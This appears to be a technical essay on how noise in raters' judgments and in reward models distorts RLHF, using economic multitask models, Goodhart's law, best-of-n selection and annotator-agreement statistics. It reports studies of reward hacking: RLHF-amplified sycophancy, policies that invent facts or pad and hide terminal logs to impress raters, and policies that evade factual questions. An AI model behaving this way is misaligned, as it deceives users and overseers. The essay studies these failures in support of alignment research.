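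Whether noise amplifies confidence or only holds back accuracy depends on how hard developers optimize. If accuracy and confidence are normally distributed under the base policy and $\beta = 1$, training on a reward equal to accuracy would raise average accuracy by 1 standard deviation and average confidence by 0.5, since confident answers are more often accurate. With the noisy reward's weights of 0.43 on accuracy and 0.29 on confidence, accuracy rises by only 0.57, while confidence still rises by 0.5. So at a fixed $\beta$, noise reduces the gain in accuracy without increasing the gain in confidence. But if developers lower $\beta$ until the policy is as far from the base policy, in KL divergence, as it would have been with the perfect reward, accuracy rises by 0.92 and confidence by 0.80 instead of 0.5.

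Discounting doesn't always produce these effects. If confidence doesn't correlate with accuracy, $w_t$ is zero and only the lower weight on accuracy remains. For a human rater, $w_t$ depends on the correlation the rater believes in, which may be wrong or even negative. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes an agent that works in a computer terminal while the rater sees only a log of the output. Depending on what the rater assumes about information missing from the log, RLHF can favor an agent that improves appearances by hiding error messages or one that does so by filling the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it succeeded.

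A simpler explanation for a preference for confident text is that raters trust it regardless of how well they can judge the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that assertive wording skewed judgments of errors, which fits either explanation. If discounting is the cause, raters should rely on tone more when the facts are harder to check, and hardly at all when they can look up the answer.

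### A reward model's own noisy measure of accuracy

The same arithmetic applies if the raters judge perfectly and the noise is in the reward model. A reward model has to infer accuracy from the text and may do so poorly, especially on unfamiliar subjects, while length and tone are easy to compute. Let $s$ now be the reward model's internal estimate of accuracy rather than the rater's impression. A least-squares fit to the raters' true judgments yields the same weights of 0.43 and 0.29. This is the errors-in-variables problem, which is also why ordinary regression fails in Zuo's model.

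*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and drownings. More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because both increase with temperature. In a simulation of 120 summer days, ice cream sales correlated with drownings at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a statistically significant spurious correlation in 92% of the runs.

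More data makes such errors more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a worthless predictor would pass a standard significance test when both measures have a reliability of 0.4. The rate was 12% with 30 observations and strong correlations, and 76% with 30,000 observations and much weaker correlations. A larger sample makes it easier to detect that the cue predicts the outcome, but does not show why it does. By the same reasoning, more comparisons will not remove a reward model's reliance on tone unless they also improve its measure of accuracy.

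Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that the error rate is highest at moderate reliability and falls when reliability is very low. That would count against the claim that noisier qualities lose more credit to visible cues. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced the pattern to an assumption that the cue and the true cause are equally hard to measure. If the cue is easy to measure, its undeserved credit grows steadily as the measure of the true cause gets worse. This second case fits reward models better, since they can measure length almost exactly.

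These results come from linear regression, but a reward model is a neural network trained with a logistic loss. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) corrects for noisy measures of users' preferences by dividing a coefficient by its reliability, but notes that this is a first approximation in a nonlinear model, where measurement error can distort a relationship as well as weaken it. The figure of 0.29 is therefore only illustrative. The direction of the effect probably holds more widely, because any method that predicts raters' choices well will use a cue that carries information its other inputs lack.

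Raters' random errors average out over many judgments, but a reward model makes the same error each time it scores a given response. The policy can therefore learn to produce responses whose accuracy the reward model overestimates, which is the kind of failure that accounts of Goodhart's law describe.

### Limited data favors simple features

Reward models often exaggerate tendencies in their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that the longer response wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. The measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which also examined policies trained on these rewards. On two of its three datasets, reward improved little among responses of similar length, so most of the gain came from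 longer outputs.

A shortage of data alone does not explain the exaggeration. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reward that depends on two correlated qualities. The most informative comparisons are those in which each response is better on a different quality. If the qualities are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, these make up a share $\frac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of all pairs, which is a third at $\rho = 0.5$ and only 14% at $\rho = 0.9$. With few such pairs, the fitted weights become unstable, but they can err in either direction, so simple features gain no systematic advantage.

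Regularization can make a model learn a spurious relationship. To keep a model from fitting chance patterns, developers often penalize large weights, as in ridge regression, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies labels that depend only on a core feature, which is correlated with a spurious feature. Without regularization, linear regression on average learns no relationship between the spurious feature and the labels. With regularization, its predictions depend partly on the spurious feature.

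In the two-quality example, suppose accuracy has a true weight of 1 and confidence has a true weight of 0, with a correlation of 0.5 and no noise. A ridge penalty of $\lambda = 1$ changes the weights to 0.47 and 0.13, because spreading weight over two correlated features keeps the sum of squared weights small. The penalty has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance $\lambda$ to every feature. It affects features less if they vary a lot in the model's internal representation, since they need only small weights to have a large effect. If confidence has three times the spread of accuracy in that representation, its weight per standard deviation rises to 0.25. With an enormous spread, it approaches 0.29, the figure from the errors-in-variables example.

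Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty would increase reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on comparisons from the same source will therefore accept some reliance on that feature. They also show that a simple over-parameterized model behaves like a regularized regression, so a large model may rely on the feature even without an explicit penalty. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) warns that a learned reward can predict held-out preferences almost perfectly using features that only correlate with what people value, then fail once a policy optimizes it.

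Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), once a language model has learned an easy feature that predicts its training text, the loss drops, and harder features may remain unlearned. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat reward models' bias toward length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as instances of the same problem, known as shortcut learning.

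Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when a shortcut will win. They treat learning as compression, in which a good rule gives the shortest total description of the rule itself and of the labels it fails to predict. Roughly, training settles on the rule that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe rule $p$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes through imperfect prediction. Suppose a rule based on accuracy takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a rule based on length, but saves 0.05 bits per comparison. It pays off only after 20,000 comparisons. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, where color served as a misleading shortcut, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched from simple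 to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

Noise makes labels less informative. When most comparisons are fairly close, random misperception with a divisor of 1.54, as in the first example, reduces the better rule's advantage by a factor of about $1.54^2$, or 2.4. About 48,000 comparisons are then needed before the accuracy rule is worth learning. So noise that shrinks all weights equally with unlimited data can still favor simple features when data is limited.

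Unlike the multitask prediction, this effect doesn't depend on which quality the raters misperceive. Noise in their judgments of tone, or of anything else that sways their choices, would also make the extra comparisons necessary and prolong the reliance on length. Accuracy is at a disadvantage because it is hard to compute from the text, which can be true even of facts that raters judge reliably.

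More data does not guarantee a better rule. In Marty and colleagues' theory, a model trained on enough data learns whatever best predicts the labels, including complicated patterns that hold only in the training data. For a reward model, such patterns could include the raters' biases.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet provide some evidence that reward models rely on style more than their training data requires. They tested a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, rewritten in plainer or more elaborate styles. It chose the correct answer 88% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, but only 42% of the time when the incorrect one was. They then estimated how each training pair affected these scores, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model on them. Accuracy rose to 57% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate and fell to 74% when the correct one was, while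 overall accuracy on the test barely changed. The comparisons could evidently support a less style-dependent reward model, but since reweighting also changed the balance of the data, the experiment can't separate a bias in the labels from a bias in learning.

Other findings suggest that easy features don't always gain. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favors verbose answers, whereas state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one shortcut can strengthen others when a reward model relies on several correlated cues that each carry some information about quality. Shortcuts can also form without noise. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes reliance on such cues to an average tilt of the labels toward the cue and to a correlation between the cue and real quality.

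According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a fixed weighted sum of several rewards can steer a model toward those that are easier to earn or that provide more frequent feedback, even when every reward is valid. An increase in formatting during training is therefore weak evidence of measurement noise unless researchers also examine the reward weights.

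### Penalizing disagreement restores risk aversion

Developers can make a policy averse to risk on purpose. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and scored each response by

$$\text{mean of the five scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the five scores}.$$

The five models form an ensemble, and the variance of their scores for a response is the ensemble variance. The aim is to stop the policy from exploiting one faulty model that scores a bad response highly. Averaging alone doesn't prevent this if the faulty score is high enough.

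The formula resembles what a contract is worth to Holmström and Milgrom's worker, with $r$ again standing for risk aversion.

| | Worker in the 1991 model | Policy with a variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | Average pay | Average score of the ensemble |
| Cost of risk | $r/2$ times the variance of pay | $\lambda$ times the ensemble variance |
| Other cost | Effort | KL divergence from the base policy |
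| Source of the variance | Luck in the signals | Disagreement among reward models |
| Can the agent change it? | No, under a given linear contract | Yes, by giving a different response |

Risk aversion works differently in the last row. With a variance penalty, noise can change behavior even if no one rewrites a contract, because the policy scores higher when it avoids responses on which the reward models disagree.

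Suppose the reward models agree about a typical response but give different weights to each quality, with an average weight of $w_j$ and a variance of $s_j^2$ across the ensemble. If these differences are independent across qualities, a response that departs from the typical one by $q_j$ in each quality has an ensemble variance of $\sum_j s_j^2 q_j^2$. When the qualities are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 under the base policy, the exact solution from the first section shifts the average of quality $j$ by

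$$m_j = \frac{w_j}{\beta + 2\lambda s_j^2}.$$

With $w_j = \beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, which corresponds to $r = 1$, variances of 0.25 and 4 give shifts of 0.8 and 0.2. Without the penalty, both qualities would rise by 1. These numbers again match the 1991 example, but partly because $\beta$ is set to 1. A higher cost of effort makes the 1991 pay weights more sensitive to noise, whereas a higher $\beta$ makes the policy's shifts less sensitive to disagreement, because there is little disagreement when the policy stays close to typical responses.

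Because $q_j$ is squared, the penalty also discourages change in both directions. A response that is unusually low in a disputed quality is penalized as much as one that is unusually high. This tends to keep the quality near its usual level, whereas a worker whose tasks compete for the same hours might abandon the noisy task altogether.

Coste and colleagues also tried using the lowest of the five scores. This is cautious too, but the deduction from the mean grows with the scores' standard deviation rather than their variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

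How closely either method reproduces the multitask prediction depends on what the reward models disagree about, which may differ from what raters find hard to judge. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on identical data, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. To imitate human disagreement, they mislabeled 25% of the pairs in some experiments, but all five models were trained on the same wrong labels. If raters rely on confidence because they can't check the facts, all five models may learn a weight of about 0.29 on it. Because the models share this error, it adds nothing to the ensemble variance. The penalty would then discourage qualities that the models weigh differently and leave the reward for confidence intact.

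Standard RLHF often uses only one reward model, so there is no ensemble variance to subtract. This kind of risk aversion therefore can't explain why policies trained with a single reward model write longer or more confident answers.

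## What do Goodhart accounts predict instead?

Explanations based on Goodhart's law start from the tendency of optimization to favor responses with noisy scores. It favors them because an error that raises a score counts just as much as real quality. A policy trained on a single reward model gains nothing by avoiding such responses.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mechanism that involves noise, called regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best.

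### How selection favors errors

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding its estimates of the response's accuracy and clarity. Across the base policy's responses, true accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1. The reward model measures clarity exactly, but its estimate of accuracy contains an error with mean zero and variance 2. If accuracy, clarity and the error are independent and normally distributed, the score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

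The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For any quality $q$, the average gain from best-of-16 is

$$1.77 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, r)}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}.$$

True accuracy and clarity each gain $1.77 \times 1/2$, or 0.88 points, while the error gains 1.77. Without the error, the score's standard deviation would be 1.41, and accuracy and clarity would each gain 1.25.

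Noise in the measure of accuracy has slowed improvement in clarity exactly as much as improvement in accuracy. In the multitask model with separate tasks, it would slow only improvement in accuracy. Apparent accuracy rises by 2.65 points, more than twice as much as it would without noise, so a developer who watches the scores will think accuracy is improving unusually fast.

According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayesian estimate corrects for the noise. Here the correction multiplies apparent accuracy by its reliability of one third before adding clarity. The last column of the table shows the result.

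| Average gain from best-of-16 | No error | Error in accuracy | Same error, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Clarity | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| Error | 0 | 1.77 | 1.02 |
| Apparent accuracy | 1.25 | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| True accuracy plus clarity | 2.50 | 1.77 | 2.04 |

Discounting recovers some of the lost quality, but only by giving up on accuracy and selecting mostly for clarity. A developer who corrects well for regressional Goodhart will therefore produce the multitask pattern that Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, while one who ignores the noise will see gains in both qualities slow together.

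Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for noise of this kind. If the score is the true reward plus independent normal error, a response's expected lead in true reward is its lead in score multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

In the example this fraction is one half, so the winner's lead of 3.53 points contains 1.77 points of real quality.

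Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic to predict how much of the parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested it on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that does best on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang scored each candidate on 600 questions, used a few of them to pick winners, and used the rest to measure the winners' real performance. When they picked winners using 16 questions, a winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. A model of the noise predicted this proportion with an average error of about 3 percentage points. The only noise came from the choice of questions, so selection can favor errors even when the scores have no systematic bias.

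### Which behaviors the error inflates

What users notice depends on where the error comes from. If all of it comes from a confident tone, because the reward model scores confident answers as if they were more accurate, confidence rises by 1.25 standard deviations under best-of-16, more than either true quality does. If a hundred unrelated features of the text contribute equally to the error instead, each rises by only 0.125 standard deviations. The loss of true quality is the same, but in the second case no single behavior grows enough for users to notice.

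In training, the error must also occur consistently with some feature of the text. If it changed at random each time the reward model scored a response, best-of-n would still select on it, but a policy could not learn from it.

Whether noise slows improvement in the true qualities during training depends on whether developers fix the KL coefficient $\beta$ or the KL divergence from the base policy. With normally distributed qualities, the exact solution for a fixed $\beta$ raises true accuracy and clarity by $1/\beta$ each, with or without the error. The error adds $2/\beta$ to the gain in apparent accuracy and doubles the divergence. If developers instead raise $\beta$ to keep the divergence at its error-free level, true accuracy and clarity both gain 29% less, the same proportional loss as in best-of-16.

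The effect of added error also depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to each prompt and divides each response's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, show that a quality's early growth under GRPO is proportional to its covariance with the reward after this division. Added error increases the standard deviation and so slows the early growth of every quality, by 29% in the example. RLOO, which they also used, subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide by the standard deviation, so added error would not slow early growth in the true qualities.

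### When more optimization makes responses worse

When a reward model's error is independent and normal, part of the optimization raises the error instead of true quality, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose, peaked, and then fell. The researchers concluded that either the errors did not follow the simple noise model or another Goodhart mechanism was at work.

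Even if a reward model's errors average zero, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality when the size of the errors depends on the response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true quality has a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. More than 99% of the responses that score above 4 are then within that middle range, with scores raised by error. However high the cutoff, the responses above it have an average true quality of no more than about 1. The paper proves that if the error were independent of quality, this average would keep rising with the cutoff, unless extreme errors were much more common than in a normal distribution. It found no such heavy tails in the reward models it examined, and suggests that the decline Gao and colleagues observed came from dependence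 between error and quality.

A similar problem arises if incorrect responses get more variable scores than correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose both kinds are equally common, correct responses score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-2 then chooses a correct response 59% of the time. But 6.7% of incorrect responses score above 3, compared with 2.3% of correct ones, so best-of-n will usually choose an incorrect response when $n$ is large enough.

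Noise in judging accuracy could take this form, since a fluent but made-up answer may be harder for raters and reward models to assess than a plain correct one. The average amount of noise would then predict the damage poorly, and researchers would also need to know which responses receive the largest errors.

### Predicting a behavior from its covariance with reward

The best-of-16 example assumed normal distributions and a known error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that requires neither. For any bounded measure $g$ of behavior, such as whether a response agrees with the user, optimization changes its average on a given prompt by

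$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

where the covariances and the expectation in the middle expression are over the base policy's responses. To first order, when optimization is weak and $\beta$ is large, this gives the covariance rule from the first section. An error that is independent of a behavior adds nothing to the behavior's covariance with the reward, whereas an error that the behavior causes counts in full.

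For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, the first-order change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times \big(\text{average reward with the behavior} - \text{average reward without it}\big),$$

where $p$ is the share of base-policy responses that show it. Best-of-n follows a similar rule. The exact change is $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of base-policy responses that score no higher than the one in question.

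Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward gap to raters' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. This average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement 57% of the time, but the average log-odds are −0.08, and weak optimization makes agreement slightly less common.

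Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human preferences score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for reward models of very different sizes.

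They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimization. A separate policy wrote $n$ responses to each of the same prompts, and a reward model picked the best one. Larger $n$ made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree where correction had scored higher. The policy also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but the reported comparison pools all prompts, so it doesn't test whether the sign predicts the effect.

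The instructions that produced the two sets of responses may also have changed their style. Agreeing responses might have been more encouraging or less hedged, for example, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. The experiment therefore can't show how much of each reward gap was a reward for agreement itself, although it does show that the gaps predict which way behavior moves.

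The first-order rule can also fail under strong optimization. In a variant of one of the paper's counterexamples, every agreeing response scores 1, while a correction scores 10 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average score, so if half the base policy's responses agree, optimization at $\beta = 5$ raises that share to 53%. Under stronger optimization, at $\beta = 1$, the rare excellent corrections dominate and the share falls to about 1%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a reward correlates with quality among ordinary responses but strong optimization finds a rare response that exploits the reward.

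### How well covariance forecasts training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the covariance rule in actual reinforcement learning. They started from six policies they had already trained with RLHF, and edited the reward model to raise or lower the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then trained each policy for 200 more steps under each of eight edited reward models and a control, which made 54 runs in total. Before the runs, they sampled responses from each starting policy and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in reward.

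Under two of the edits, responses grew so long that the researchers excluded those runs from the main analysis, following a rule they had set in advance. The other six edits gave 24 changes across the four features. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign at every starting policy, and all 20 signs were correct. For headers, list markers and length, the forecast explained 82% of the size of the changes. A rival forecast used the covariances among the features and reward weights, which the researchers estimated by deleting a feature and measuring the drop in score. It also got all 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the size.

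Length accounted for almost all of the difference. For length, the reward weights explained 7% of the response and the covariance explained 84%. When the reward for headers rose, long responses with many headers also gained, which a list of formatting weights could not capture. The weights were also not additive. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

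The same method predicted the error itself less reliably. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured excess reward, the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20–30, their forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. But when they replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, the forecast order held until the end of training. Covariance in the starting policy predicted formatting and length for 200 steps, but sometimes predicted the growth of error for only a few dozen.

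An earlier experiment from the same group separates errors that earn higher reward from errors that merely go unpenalized. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models, built on Qwen and Llama, that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons and could not check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented information about nonexistent laws, studies and companies in 97–100% of tests. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained on it invented information in only 17% and 30% of tests, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

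By contrast, training barely changed how often the policies followed a user's wrong suggestions. Both reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, although stronger reward models scored the sycophantic ones much lower. The error was large, but it did not make sycophancy more common, because sycophantic answers would have needed to score higher than the alternatives.

### Variation in the base policy

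The factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance rule means that a behavior can't change much at first if nearly all or nearly none of the responses show it. Suppose a behavior earns half a point of extra reward and $\beta = 1$. If half of the base policy's responses show the behavior, its share rises by about 12 percentage points. If 2% show it, the share rises by about 1 point. Best-of-n also caps the increase. A behavior found in one response in 1,000 can appear in at most 1.6% of best-of-16 choices. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy can hardly grow in a policy that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

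Reinforcement learning can get around this limit over many steps, because each step samples from the updated policy. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess reward after 600 training steps, but none under best-of-n, which could only choose among the original policy's responses.

Low variation in the reward slows training overall. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance under the starting policy. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore at least doubles this lower bound. The bound holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, so training can be slow even with a reward model that orders every pair correctly, if it gives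 likely responses nearly the same score.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. They used a high-quality reward model as the true reward. One of the others ranked every pair the same way but compressed the differences between scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on the starting policy's own responses |
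|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Ranking the learned reward models and the compressed one by variance gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much training reward increased after one epoch. Training on the compressed model improved true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward, though the learned models led to an earlier plateau or decline with further training.

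Variance that comes from error doesn't help in this way. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the gain did not carry over to true reward. Noise can slow training or speed it up, depending on whether it shrinks the differences between scores or adds false ones.

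Variation in the base policy also complicates any test of the multitask prediction, because it raises both reliability and growth. Suppose raters value two qualities equally and judge both with a noise variance of 1, but the first quality has a variance of 4 across the base policy's responses and the second a variance of 0.25, so their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the noise averages out and the reward model learns equal weights, the first quality grows by $4/\beta$ and the second by $0.25/\beta$. The more reliable quality grows 16 times as much, or four times as much when each is measured in its own standard deviations under the base policy, even though noise affected neither.

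A correlation between reliability and growth is therefore weak evidence unless researchers account for how much each quality varied under the base policy. For independent qualities, they can divide growth by that variance, which gives $1/\beta$ for both in this example. For correlated qualities, they need each quality's full covariance with the reward.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang's application of the multitask model to RLHF ranks qualities by a different standard. Their distortion index compares the weight that guides the policy with the weight that people would want:

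$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda).$$

Here $w_i$ is the true value of quality $i$, $r_i$ is its reward weight, and $\lambda$ is the degree to which the reward, rather than the developer's real objective, determines the policy's behavior. If the evaluation leaves a quality out, $r_i$ is zero and the index is $1-\lambda$, the lowest possible value. Wang and Huang predict that the policy will put too much effort into a quality whose index is above 1 and too little into one whose index is below 1.

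Suppose $\lambda = 0.8$ and a policy divides its effort among three qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Quality | True value | Reward weight | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 76% | 63% |
| Friendly tone | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 5% | 35% |
| Admitting uncertainty | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 19% | 2% |

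Friendly tone gets seven times its ideal share, and admissions of uncertainty almost disappear. Accuracy still gets the most effort despite its low index, because its true value is high. Wang and Huang's proof that a higher index means more effort assumes that all true values are equal. In general, the index describes how a quality's effort departs from the ideal, not how much effort it gets. Because total effort is fixed, the departure also depends on how each index compares with the others. If there were two qualities with indices of 1.5 and 3, the first would get less than its ideal share even though its index is above 1.

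Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before deployment. They would get the true values from surveys of users or experts, and the reward weights from the reward model's gradients or from small changes to responses. The formatting experiment suggests that such weights would often predict the direction of a change correctly but miss much of its size, especially for features such as length that vary with other features.

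The index has no term for noise. If accuracy became harder to judge but kept its reward weight of 1, its index would still be 0.6. Like the factory experiment in Fujian, a successful test of the index would show that behavior follows the weights, but not whether noise reduces those weights.

### Where the predictions differ

If accuracy becomes noisier to measure while developers keep $n$ or the KL divergence from the base policy the same, the two accounts predict different results. In the multitask model, the weight on accuracy falls, so both true and apparent accuracy grow less. Under selection on error, the weight stays the same, but part of the optimization now selects for measurement error. If noise also lowers the weight in one of the ways described in the previous section, the two effects combine, as in the discounted version of the best-of-16 example.

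Slower growth in true accuracy fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure accuracy independently of the reward model and also track the other qualities. The table assumes that the error is additive and independent of true quality. The predictions for the distortion index assume that reward weights change only if the error itself rewards some behavior.

| Outcome when accuracy becomes noisier | Multitask model | Selection on error | Distortion index | Where they agree |
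|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | Grows less | Grows less | No direct effect | Multitask model and selection on error |
| Apparent accuracy | Grows less | Grows more | No direct effect | Nowhere |
| Other qualities | Unchanged if tasks are separate; may grow more or less if they compete for effort | Grow less, in the same proportion as true accuracy | No direct effect | Multitask model and index, if tasks are separate |
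| Behavior that produces the error | No prediction, since the noise is luck | Grows | Grows if the error gives it a reward weight | Selection on error and index, if the error recurs with that behavior |

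## How much do annotators disagree about each quality?

The multitask prediction depends on raters judging format more reliably than accuracy. *HelpSteer2*, the best-known dataset with separate ratings for several qualities, seems to contradict this, since its annotators agreed more about correctness than about verbosity. Whether they also judged correctness with less noise depends on how researchers measure agreement and what people disagree about.

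### Agreement in HelpSteer2

At least three people rated each *HelpSteer2* response from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences much more than small ones. It equals 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Quality | Initial ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
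|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. If the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. The company supplying the annotators also removed ratings from people who often disagreed with others or whom it distrusted. For the final dataset, the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In total, the researchers and the company discarded about half of all annotations.

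The last step raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The filter used helpfulness ratings, which correlate closely with correctness, so it widened correctness's lead in agreement, although correctness was already ahead in the initial ratings.

That lead doesn't prove that annotators can check facts. Someone who finds an answer helpful may mark it correct without looking anything up.

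### What kappa measures

For two raters and two labels, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each kept the same overall share of labels but assigned them at random. Gwet's AC1, a common alternative, has the same form but sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items that get one of the labels.

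Suppose two raters label responses as coherent or incoherent, and each independently gets 10% of them wrong. They agree on 82% of responses whatever the mix, but kappa depends heavily on how many responses are coherent:

| | Half of responses coherent | 95% of responses coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 50% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Chance agreement (AC1) | 50% | 24% |
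| AC1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

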